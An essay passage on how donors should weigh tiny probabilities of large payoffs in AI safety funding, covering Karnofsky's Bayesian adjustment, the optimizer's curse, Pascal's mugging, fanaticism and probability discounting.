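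A donor has to judge such an estimate by the reasoning behind it because, as with forecasts of extinction, the outcome would be little help in checking it. Failure is likely whether the chance of success is one in a million or one in ten, so it would hardly show which estimate was right. Success would come too late to inform the donor's decision.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom point out in *Anthropic Shadow* that even frequencies taken from a real record systematically understate the risk of disasters that would have prevented people from existing, because people can't find any such disaster in their own planet's past.

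GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should hesitate more over an action when they are less certain of the reasoning behind it, even if the estimated probability is the same.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky used this example in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate corrects for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. A beer with three 5-star reviews then scores about 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70.

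Karnofsky thought that estimates of what a donation achieves need the same treatment. Before seeing any estimate, a donor has some idea of how much good actions usually do, which statisticians call a prior. In his model the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with variance a. The estimate is E, and its error has variance b. The corrected value is:

corrected value = E × a ÷ (a + b)

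The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread. If a is 1, the formula gives these results:

| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |

If an estimate's error is as large as the estimate, a bigger claim is worth less than a smaller one. Karnofsky thought this was the right answer to Pascal's mugging. A stranger who threatens to hurt one person unless you pay him deserves more attention than one who threatens to hurt a hundred, because the smaller threat is more believable.

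Karnofsky's formula discounts large estimates much more than people usually do. Giving an estimate of a million a 99.99% chance of being worthless may feel very cautious, but it still leaves an expected value of 100, whereas the formula leaves a millionth. This large discount depends on the error growing along with the estimate. In the table, raising the estimate from 10 to 1,000 while its error stays at 10 raises the corrected value from about 0.1 to about 10.

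Combining independent estimates also reduces the error. A hundred independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, are as informative as one estimate of 10 with an error of 1, so the corrected value rises from 0.1 to 5. Karnofsky therefore prefers conclusions that several unrelated lines of reasoning support.

He trusted his intuitions more than the model, whose mathematics Dario Amodei worked out for him, and didn't suggest that donors should normally calculate the correction. One of his practical worries was that if donors simply followed the highest estimate, a charity would do best to announce a project with an enormous theoretical payoff and keep quiet about its progress.

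### What a prior with heavier tails changes

In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply funded by MIRI, Steven Kaas (2013) accepted that high returns are rare and that a rough estimate may be a fluke. He illustrated this with an invented charity that develops "metawidgets", which have a 49.99% chance of being worthless, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. An analysis that gives the right value half the time, and otherwise one of the three values at random, puts their worth at 100. This makes 100 four times as likely relative to the other two values, but raises the expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54.

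If the top value is 10,000 instead, the same analysis gives an expected value of about 4.5, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. A low prior therefore offsets a large claimed payoff only if the probability falls faster than the payoff rises.

In Karnofsky's model, a value ten standard deviations above the centre is about 10²² times less likely than the central value. Kaas asks the reader to imagine a coin that always lands heads if there is a vast future that people can save, and is otherwise fair. Each head doubles the odds that such a future exists. Someone who starts at one in 10²² needs about 73 heads in a row to think it as likely as not. Most people would change their minds much sooner, so their real prior can't be that low.

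Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, tested the normal prior against past evidence. Vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich countries. A normal prior puts the chance that a charity is more than seven standard deviations better than the median at less than one in a hundred billion, so a donor who relied on it might have dismissed some of the best charities.

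A log-normal prior, which is a bell curve over orders of magnitude, allows more extreme values than a normal prior. Suppose the prior is centred on 1, and both the prior and the error of an estimate of 1,000 have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The corrected median is then about 32. The corrected average is higher, about 120, because the largest possible values pull it up. By comparison, the normal prior gave a corrected estimate of 0.001 when the error was 1,000.

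Kaas also tried a power law, whose tail is heavier still. He supposed that the chance of a charity saving at least X lives per million dollars is:

chance = (10 ÷ X)^1.5

One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second figure is a hundred times larger but a thousand times less likely, so the evidence for it has to be about ten times as strong to make up the difference. That is a modest requirement, since people routinely overcome much longer odds, for example when they recognise a friend in a foreign city.

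If the exponent is 0.9 instead of 1.5, a claim a hundred times larger is only about 63 times less likely. Larger claims then carry more weight, so the mugger wins by naming a big enough number. Karnofsky sees this as a reason to reject such priors. Kaas objects that a probability has to come from a model of the world, and that we can't choose one just because it leads to sensible-sounding decisions. I think Kaas is right about that, but the donor then needs another reason not to pay the mugger. Kaas lists several, including a limit on how much any outcome can be worth.

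A donor who applies the full adjustment may also count the same scepticism twice if the person who made the estimate has already lowered it because it looked too good to be true.

### Where Karnofsky and his critics agreed

Kaas and Karnofsky disagreed less than Kaas's title suggests. In a comment under the post, Karnofsky wrote that he thought his adjustment defeated the argument for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and makes no strong case that it can help. He said he had never thought it defeated the argument for existential risk charity in general. Both agreed that a vast possible payoff neither rules out a donation nor justifies it, and that a donor needs a good argument that the particular project will work. They probably disagreed about whether MIRI had such an argument.

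Karnofsky also explained that his prior was about how much better one action is than another. Saving a child from malaria may also have a small chance of affecting the distant future, through what the child and her descendants do. A calculation that counts such effects for AI safety but not for mosquito nets will exaggerate the difference between them.

In the comments under Karnofsky's original post, Toby Ord also agreed that donors should pull rough estimates towards a prior, just as you should expect someone who scores 150 on an IQ test to score lower on the next one. But he thought a bell curve was the wrong shape for the prior in cases like Pascal's mugging. He added that none of this counts against maximising expected value, only against calculating it badly.

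In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky listed the importance of risks from advanced AI among the subjects on which his views had changed fairly dramatically.

### The optimizer's curse

A further bias, called the optimizer's curse, appears when someone compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest one is probably too high, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be picked.

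Suppose that ten well-studied charities and ten speculative ones all save 100 lives per million dollars. The estimates have normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 10 lives for the well-studied charities and 100 for the speculative ones. On average, the highest estimate will be about 115 lives in the well-studied group and about 254 in the speculative group. A donor who takes the estimates literally will nearly always choose a speculative charity and, on average, will expect it to save more than twice as many lives as it does.

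Greaves and MacAskill compared AI safety, pandemics, asteroids and mosquito nets, and AI safety, the cause with the least evidence, came out best. The curse would produce this pattern, but it alone doesn't explain an advantage of several thousandfold, and AI safety might also have come out best because it really is better.

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's adjustment and another proposed remedy by Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI. Karnofsky's adjustment removes the curse if the donor knows the right prior and the size of each error. In the example above, it would bring every estimate back to 100, because there are no real differences between the charities. Donors who choose by instinct have the same problem, since they also compare uncertain options and pick the one that seems best.

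### The chance that the argument is wrong

Karnofsky's correction usually makes a speculative project look worse. Another correction makes a tiny probability of success look too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied reports that give a catastrophe a minute probability. Such a figure is the probability if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. The same reasoning applies to a minute probability of success:

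chance of success = (chance if the argument is right × chance that it is right) + (chance if it is wrong × chance that it is wrong)

Take an argument that gives safe general AI one chance in a million. Suppose it has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that success is 10% likely if it is. The total is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The total is one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. To keep the total below two in a million, the pessimist would have to put the chance of a mistake at about one in 100,000 or less.

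Few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Hospital studies suggest that staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The literature on existential risk also contains errors, such as Bostrom's factor of ten billion.

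Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in a calculation from errors in the model and in the theory behind the model. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of twenty steps towards safe AI may multiply correctly but leave out another route to success, which is a fault in the model. She may also be wrong to think that training resembles evolution, which is a fault in the theory. If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 99% chance of being adequate, given that the others are, the chance that all three are adequate is about 97%.

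A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, have a one in 10,000 chance of both being wrong, which lowers the estimate of success from one in 1,000 to about one in 90,000. But most arguments for near-certain doom share assumptions about what training does to a system's goals, so they could easily be wrong together.

The pessimist's best reply is to dispute the 10% chance of success if the argument for doom fails, because other arguments may still make success unlikely. If that chance is only 0.1%, the total is about one in 90,000, which is still eleven times the original figure. The correction is compatible with pessimism, since someone who raises their estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand still expects to fail.

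The same reasoning lowers a probability that is extremely close to 100%. But it doesn't necessarily raise the marginal chance, because a project's effect, unlike a probability, can be negative. If a donor's argument for a project is wrong, the project might have no effect or make things worse. Even if she is confident that the world's chance of success is higher than one in a million, she hasn't necessarily learned that her donation does more than she thought.

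Physicists have also faced this problem, over the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, which *Probing the Improbable* uses as its test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the physicists have misunderstood something.

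### Matthews and the missing zeroes

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews came away worried from a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reprints excerpts from his Vox article about it. He wrote that people there kept telling him that even an extremely small chance of reducing AI risk outweighs the fight against poverty, because 10⁵² future lives are at stake. Matthews objected that this logic could justify almost anything, including paying a wizard who asks for $10.

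Matthews also objected that the probabilities are made up. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might lower the chance of doom by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, or by about 10⁻⁶⁵, which would save a ten-trillionth of a life. He didn't believe that anyone understands the risks well enough to tell which. His critics counted the zeroes in his figures differently. Ryan Carey gave the two figures as 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵⁰, and Scott Alexander as 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻⁶⁶.

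Carey accused Matthews of mistaking deep uncertainty for deep scepticism. Matthews had doubted whether general AI is possible, whether intelligence would give it power over people, whether it would have goals of its own, and whether anyone can define friendliness. Carey answered that someone who is only unsure about these things should give them probabilities nearer to 50%. If the four conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 1 in 16 at 50% each, and 1 in 10,000 at 10% each. At 10% each, if $1,000 is a ten-millionth of the money the work needs and each dollar helps equally, the donation adds 10⁻¹¹ to the chance of success, a million times Matthews's higher figure.

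In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Alexander tried to show how small 10⁻⁶⁶ is by imagining a researcher about to switch on an unfriendly superintelligence. In that same second, a tornado sucks him up, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. He has also just won the lottery for the second time in a row, and the presidential election has ended in a tie between Trump and Sanders. Alexander's rough odds for all this multiply to 10⁻⁶⁵, so anyone who puts the chance of the donation making the difference at 10⁻⁶⁶ thinks this story is ten times as likely.

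He concluded that "nothing is ever 10^-66", which goes slightly too far, because if a computer picks a whole number at random between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, each number has a chance of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Karnofsky used this example to show that a single observation can overturn a tiny probability, since people believe the number the computer displays. But the computer's method is simple and well understood, unlike the influence of a donation on the future.

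Alexander's story also doesn't resolve a milder version of the complaint. If $1,000 lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁰, it saves present lives at $1,250 each, which is cheaper than GiveWell's best charities. If it lowers the risk by 10⁻¹², each life costs $125,000. Both risk reductions are believable, and I doubt anyone can tell which is closer to the truth. Donors who count only present people therefore face much the same difficulty as Matthews, though with far less extreme numbers. The donation might also do nothing or some harm, which a story about tornadoes can't rule out.

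MIRI replied that Matthews had misunderstood its case, which rested on a high probability of disaster if nobody acted. It didn't want people to donate "just in case", and said it would turn to other research if it concluded that the danger was very unlikely. Matthews had also heard Bostrom call the probability "low", but Bostrom explained that he had meant the chance that any one member of the audience would save the world.

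Matthews (2026) has since written, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, that it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong to dismiss AI. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. His mistake is a good reason to trust the people he met in 2015 more on where AI is heading. But it doesn't affect his point about arithmetic, because somebody can be right about the importance of AI and still not know what $1,000 achieves.

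### Funding a race against the nanobots

A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum jokingly took the arithmetic to its conclusion. In 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, mainly because he feared a war fought with nanotechnology, machines built on the scale of molecules. He expected the war before 2015, possibly as early as 2003, and proposed building a superintelligence first. Others feared "grey goo", runaway machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything.

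The satirist supposes that rushing to build friendly AI has a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving 10⁵² future lives from the nanobots:

10⁻⁴⁰ × 10⁵² = 10¹² lives

At $3,000 a life, the world should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion, many times its annual income. If there is any chance that the future contains infinitely many lives, the world should spend an infinite amount. The satirist asks donors to get in touch, claiming at least one chance in 10⁴⁸ of personally building the AI on a budget of $1 million a year.

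Karnofsky's correction would leave almost nothing of the trillion lives here, since the estimate is almost pure error. Ord and colleagues' correction would make 10⁻⁴⁰ indefensible as a probability, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is so much larger. But a mistake could lie in either direction. Hurrying might have a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of beating the nanobots and a 10⁻³⁹ chance of producing an AI that kills everyone. The same multiplication would then imply that the world should spend its quadrillions on slowing AI down.

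The joke doesn't apply to a donor who has more reason to think that a project adds one in 100,000 to the chance of success than that it subtracts as much. She can name the steps behind her estimate, ask other people to check them and change the estimate if one fails, which nobody can do with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰.

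## Whether very small probabilities should guide action at all

Suppose a donor believes, after correcting for wishful thinking and possible mistakes, that a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a higher expected value than anything else she could fund. Her donation will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether expected value is still the right guide when probabilities are this small, and whether she should fund the project depends on the answer.

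### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The dispute goes back to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that people should bet on the existence of God. He reasoned that a believer gains an infinite reward if God exists, and that any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. One reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. If belief and disbelief both carry some chance of an infinite reward, both have infinite expected value, and the calculation no longer favours either.

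In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky described a version without infinities. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

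The stranger is almost certainly lying. But Yudkowsky was thinking about Solomonoff induction, a formal rule that makes a hypothesis less probable if it takes a longer computer program to describe. Each extra binary digit in the shortest such program halves the probability. Writing "3↑↑↑↑3" takes only a few symbols, so adding it to the threat lowers the probability a little but raises the number of victims beyond comprehension. Even if the probability had millions of zeros after the decimal point, the expected number of victims would still be enormous.

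The reply about many gods works less well here. The stranger might instead kill the people only if you pay, but the two possibilities cancel only if they are equally likely. One reader pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even the slightest difference in probability is enough to favor paying. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that reasoned this way would let these tiny differences override everything else, because it would lack the human instinct to dismiss the stranger. He said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no solution.

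In the comments on Yudkowsky's post about Pascal's mugging, Robin Hanson suggested that the probability of being able to decide other people's fate should shrink in proportion to the number of people affected, because very few people in a large population can be in that position. The mugger would then gain nothing by threatening more people. Yudkowsky later objected that anyone who applied this penalty would have to reject a theory that gave her power over vast numbers of people, however good the evidence for it. The penalty would also weaken the case for AI safety work. If a claim to influence 10¹⁶ future lives started with a probability of one in 10¹⁶, the expected number of lives influenced would be one until some evidence came in.

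*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into an offer and makes Pascal the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he proposes that Pascal hand over his wallet now and get ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal sensibly replies that the larger promise is less believable, since he doubts that the man has that much money.

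The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was probably to name a probability before he heard the promise. If he thought the mugger ten times less likely to keep a promise ten times as large, raising the offer would never improve the deal. But it's hard to defend lowering the probability that way indefinitely, because somebody with unlimited magic could deliver a quadrillion happy days as easily as a thousand. Bostrom also rules out the other grounds for refusing by stipulating that Pascal doesn't mind risk, considers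 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000, and sees no upper limit to how good an outcome can be.

Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) presents a version of the mugging without magic. The mugger, who wants a pint in a pub, relies on plausible claims about the size of the future and on the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. This version is much closer to the argument for AI safety than a wizard's threat is.

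### Yudkowsky's own rule

Yudkowsky does not think the mugger's victim should pay, although critics sometimes assume that people who worry about AI must think the victim should. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs, and says that anyone who plans a life around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff is "almost certainly doomed in practice". A reader replied that the calculation already accounts for the 9,999-in-10,000 chance of being doomed.

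Yudkowsky's better reason is that the world offers so many ways to affect its future that some of them should have a medium-sized chance of working. Someone who drops everything for each 0.01% chance of something enormous will meet dozens of such chances and never get to the better ones. As rough limits, he said in the comments that he is usually happy to leave a one-off probability of 0.1% out of his calculations, but considers 10% much too high to leave out of a major strategy. He would still be uncomfortable building his life around a 10% chance.

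He applies this rule to a whole effort, not to each person's share of it. When many people work on something that will either succeed or fail, each extra dollar may raise the chance of success only slightly. He says that isn't Pascal's wager. It would be if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and somebody used the size of the payoff to end the discussion.

Thornley, by contrast, thinks that whether a case is a Pascal's mugging depends on your own chance of averting the disaster. The two could both refuse the stranger in the alley who offers to fix God's coin toss, because the stranger's whole scheme has a one-in-a-trillion chance of working. But they could disagree about a donor who raises the chance of success by one in a billion in a field with excellent prospects.

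Under Yudkowsky's rule, a donor can go ahead if one in a million is the chance that her own contribution makes the difference to a promising effort, but she should look for something else to do if it is the effort's baseline chance of success. He wrote this in 2013, when he was also defending MIRI's "medium" probability of success. Someone who has since become pessimistic enough to put the world's chance at one in 10,000 can't appeal to that argument.

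### Szilard, Fermi and invented numbers

Yudkowsky also thinks that people make up small probabilities. In his example, Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, was trying to get Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about it, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Rabi and Szilard then went to see him together, and Fermi explained that there was a remote possibility that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which might allow a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that if he had pneumonia and a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

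Yudkowsky argued that Fermi's mistake was the number itself, because nothing in the physics of the time justified a figure as low as 10%. He therefore does not see the exchange as a success for weighing a low probability by high stakes. He suspects that if Fermi had seen Rabi's reply coming, he would have said 1%, or one in 10,000, or whatever would have ended the conversation. The half-rationality of the title is ignoring tiny probabilities while also inventing them whenever a claim sounds absurd, which leads a person to ignore real dangers. Yudkowsky tests any rule about high stakes by asking whether it would ruin a planet that really was in trouble.

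Several readers who knew some nuclear physics defended Fermi, noting that nobody had yet measured whether splitting uranium releases enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. The practical routes to a bomb also all depended on uranium-235, including the plutonium route, since the reactors that made plutonium ran on it. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, and any remains only because it decays unusually slowly for a material of its kind. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, Yudkowsky conceded that Fermi's 10% estimate may have been justified, though he still couldn't see why it should be 10% and not 2% or 50%. Another reader noted that we hear about Szilard because he turned out to be right, so his case is a poor guide to how alarming ideas usually turn out.

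If 10% was a fair estimate, Rabi gave the better lesson. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Szilard's policy seems clearly right at 10%. But 10% is a thousand times as large as one in 10,000, so the story is little help to a donor whose chances really are that small.

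### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how a series of reasonable steps can lead to an absurd gamble. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of only 99.9%. You accept, and he keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

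| Trades accepted | Years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 9,206 | 10⁹²⁰⁶ | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | about 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | below 1 in 10²¹ |

An hour later you have made 50,000 trades, and you die that night. Each trade looked good by itself, but after all of them you had given up a certain year of life for a tiny chance of a longer one.

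Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently enormous one.
- A timid theory permits refusing some trade in which the chance falls very slightly, however much larger the payoff becomes.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

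The proof uses the same steps as the story. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. A finite number of slight falls can lower the probability from 1 to any number above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket in such a series must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

Giving up transitivity leaves a person open to exploitation. If she prefers each new ticket to the one before, but prefers the first to the last, she will pay the devil a penny for every trade and then pay him again to get the first ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every guaranteed finite one, which brings back Pascal's wager. Doubting the theory doesn't help much. A popular approach to moral uncertainty weighs rival theories by their expected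 utility, and under this approach anyone who gives recklessness any credence at all has to act recklessly.

None of this settles where the donor should stop. Recklessness is a claim about every probability above zero, so she can reject it because it fails at one in 10²¹ and still accept the first 13,809 trades.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Philosophers also call recklessness "fanaticism", though the definitions differ slightly. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts it and tests it on a harder case than the devil's. In this case, you have $2,000 to give to charity. You can buy mosquito nets that will certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. By expected value, you should fund the research, even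 if the nets would save a billion people.

Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people judged an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust the feeling that one in 10,000 and one in a million are much the same, but a weaker reason to trust an argument about one in 10¹⁰⁰, where nobody has any experience that could correct it.

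His positive case is mostly that the alternatives are worse. To see why, it helps to try one.

### Limits on how good an outcome can be

The most popular way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose the donor values a world containing n happy lives, past, present and future, by this formula:

value = n ÷ (n + 10 billion)

Suppose value has a ceiling of 1, ten billion lives are worth 0.5, and the first life added to an empty world is worth about 10⁻¹⁰. Bostrom's mugger, who has a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, can then offer at most 10⁻¹⁶, or a millionth of a life, which is too little to justify handing over a wallet. But a one-in-a-million chance of creating a vast future is still worth about 10⁻⁶, as much as 10,000 lives for certain. A $1 billion programme that provided that chance would cost $100,000 per equivalent life, or $1,000 if the chance were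 one in 10,000. So a ceiling on value can justify refusing the mugger while still justifying work on AI safety, depending on how high the ceiling is.

Limiting how much value an outcome can have also has unpleasant consequences. If this donor must choose between a trillion happy lives for certain and a 99% chance of 10⁵² happy lives, with none otherwise, she takes the trillion. They are worth 0.9901 on her scale, which has a limit of 1, so a 99% chance of any outcome is worth at most 0.99. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit even harder to believe for suffering, because it would mean that once enough people are in agony, adding another billion makes the outcome almost no worse.

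The formula's oddest consequence, which Wilkinson calls the Egyptology objection, arises because it counts everybody who has ever lived. If 90 billion people came before us, an extra life today adds 10⁻¹², and the best possible future adds 0.1. The one-in-a-million chance is then worth 100,000 certain lives, ten times as many as before. Discovering that another million people lived in ancient Egypt would raise its value by one more life. A donor choosing between mosquito nets and AI safety would therefore need to know how many ancient Egyptians there were, although nothing she does can affect them. Letting that number influence her choice violates what the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the argument calls background independence, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two options shouldn't change which is better.

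Wilkinson's last argument, the Indology objection, applies to some people who reject fanaticism. They would have to admit that, whatever they learned about some remote civilisation, they would prefer the long shot after learning it, yet they refuse to prefer it now. That seems irrational, because they already know what further research would lead them to choose.

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell objected in 2023 that the general principles behind these last two arguments contradict fanaticism itself. A famous gamble, the St Petersburg game, shows how this can happen with learning. A machine tosses a coin until it lands tails. You win 2 years of happy life if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one year to the expected value:

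½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no limit, so someone who follows expected value prefers the gamble to any number of years she could win from it. Suppose she has one such gamble and can swap whatever she wins for a second, identical gamble if she also gives up one year. Whatever she wins, she will want to swap. But before she sees the result, the swap is a bad deal, since it gives her the same gamble minus a year. So the fanatic also declines to choose now what she knows she would choose later.

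Russell thinks the arguments for fanaticism can survive if their principles apply only to better-behaved gambles, but he finds every remaining consistent view very strange. Wilkinson has since defended the Egyptology argument against him. Since everyone in this dispute has to accept something bizarre, it would be rash for a donor to give away her savings because one side's view currently seems slightly less strange.

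### Treating small probabilities as zero

Some people would rather ignore very unlikely outcomes altogether, an approach called probability discounting. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed that people should treat a chance of one in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such men don't worry about it. In the twentieth century the mathematician Émile Borel set the threshold for human affairs at one in a million, about a Parisian's daily risk of dying in a traffic accident. People use the same two figures for hopeless AI safety projects.

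Both examples are about a single day, and the conclusion changes over a longer period. A daily risk of one in 10,000 adds up to 3.6% over a year, which is enough to justify writing a will. Borel's Parisian has about a 2.5% chance of dying in traffic over 70 years, so he has good reason to want safer streets.

Nobody has found an obviously right threshold for ignoring small probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) suggests that very small chances violate a hidden assumption of expected utility theory, but acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains. One candidate is the assumption that luck averages out over many gambles. Somebody who takes a one-in-a-million gamble every day will probably never win, so the average is a poor guide to how her own life will go. It is more informative for a government or a large foundation. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* (October 2025)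 still describes principled thresholds as comparatively neglected.

The theory is timid at its threshold, wherever that lies. With Buffon's limit, you would accept the devil's first 9,205 trades and refuse the next, even though it multiplies the payoff by ten like all the others. By then you would have swapped a certain year of life for about a one in 10,000 chance of a far longer life, so discounting protects you only from gambles more extreme than that.

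A harder problem is how to divide up the outcomes. In a lottery with two million tickets and one winner, each ticket's chance is below Borel's limit, so someone who ignores each of these chances must conclude that nobody will win. Similarly, a project with one chance in 1,000 of preventing a catastrophe over the next century has an average chance of about one in 36 million of preventing it on any given day. Defenders of discounting can fix this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes whose combined probability is below the limit.

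They still have to decide which probability to compare with the limit. Suppose a donation raises the world's chance of success from 50% to 50.0001%. If the limit applies to outcomes, success is far above it with or without the donation, so the extra millionth counts in full. If the donation instead raises the chance from one in ten million to two in ten million, success stays below Borel's limit and the donation is worthless. Applying the limit to outcomes agrees with Yudkowsky's rule, but it also implies that you should pay Thornley's stranger in the alley, because the chance of heaven is about 50% either way and handing over your wallet raises it slightly.

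If the limit applies to the chance that your own act makes the difference, you keep the wallet. But then each member of a large group can ignore her contribution even when the group decides the matter. One estimate puts the chance of casting the decisive vote in an election with 50 million voters at between one in 50 million and one in 5 million. If everyone ignored chances that small, nobody would vote.

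Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton, defend discounting very small probabilities. Petra Kosonen argues that a trader can exploit people who do this through a series of deals that each look fair to them. Suppose you ignore chances below one in 10,000, and you own a ticket with a 1% chance of turning into a second ticket, which has a one in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion. Your overall chance of winning is one in 100,000, so you consider the first ticket worthless and pay 50 cents to exchange it for a 1% chance of $100. If you win the $100, the trader offers you the second ticket for that $100 plus another dollar. You accept, because one in 1,000 is above your limit. You now have what your first ticket would have given you, but you have spent $1.50 to get it. If you don't win the $100, you have lost 50 cents.

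An AI safety project usually has stages, since the research has to succeed before anyone can decide whether to use it. A donor who discounts small probabilities could refuse to fund the research today, yet pay heavily for the next stage if the research succeeded. Kosonen concludes that even if discounting small probabilities were right, it would not defeat the case for prioritizing the far future.

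### Everyday precautions against one-in-a-million risks

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, points out that people already act on very small probabilities in ordinary life. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash on a given flight is well below one in a million. Airlines still use aircraft that can fly on the remaining engine, train pilots for engine failure in simulators, and have them plan for it before each take-off. Each measure prevents only a fraction of this tiny risk, yet nobody regards these precautions as a case of Pascal's mugging. People also vote in large elections, inspect buildings that would almost certainly have stood up anyway, and search for asteroids that have perhaps one chance in a million of hitting us this century.

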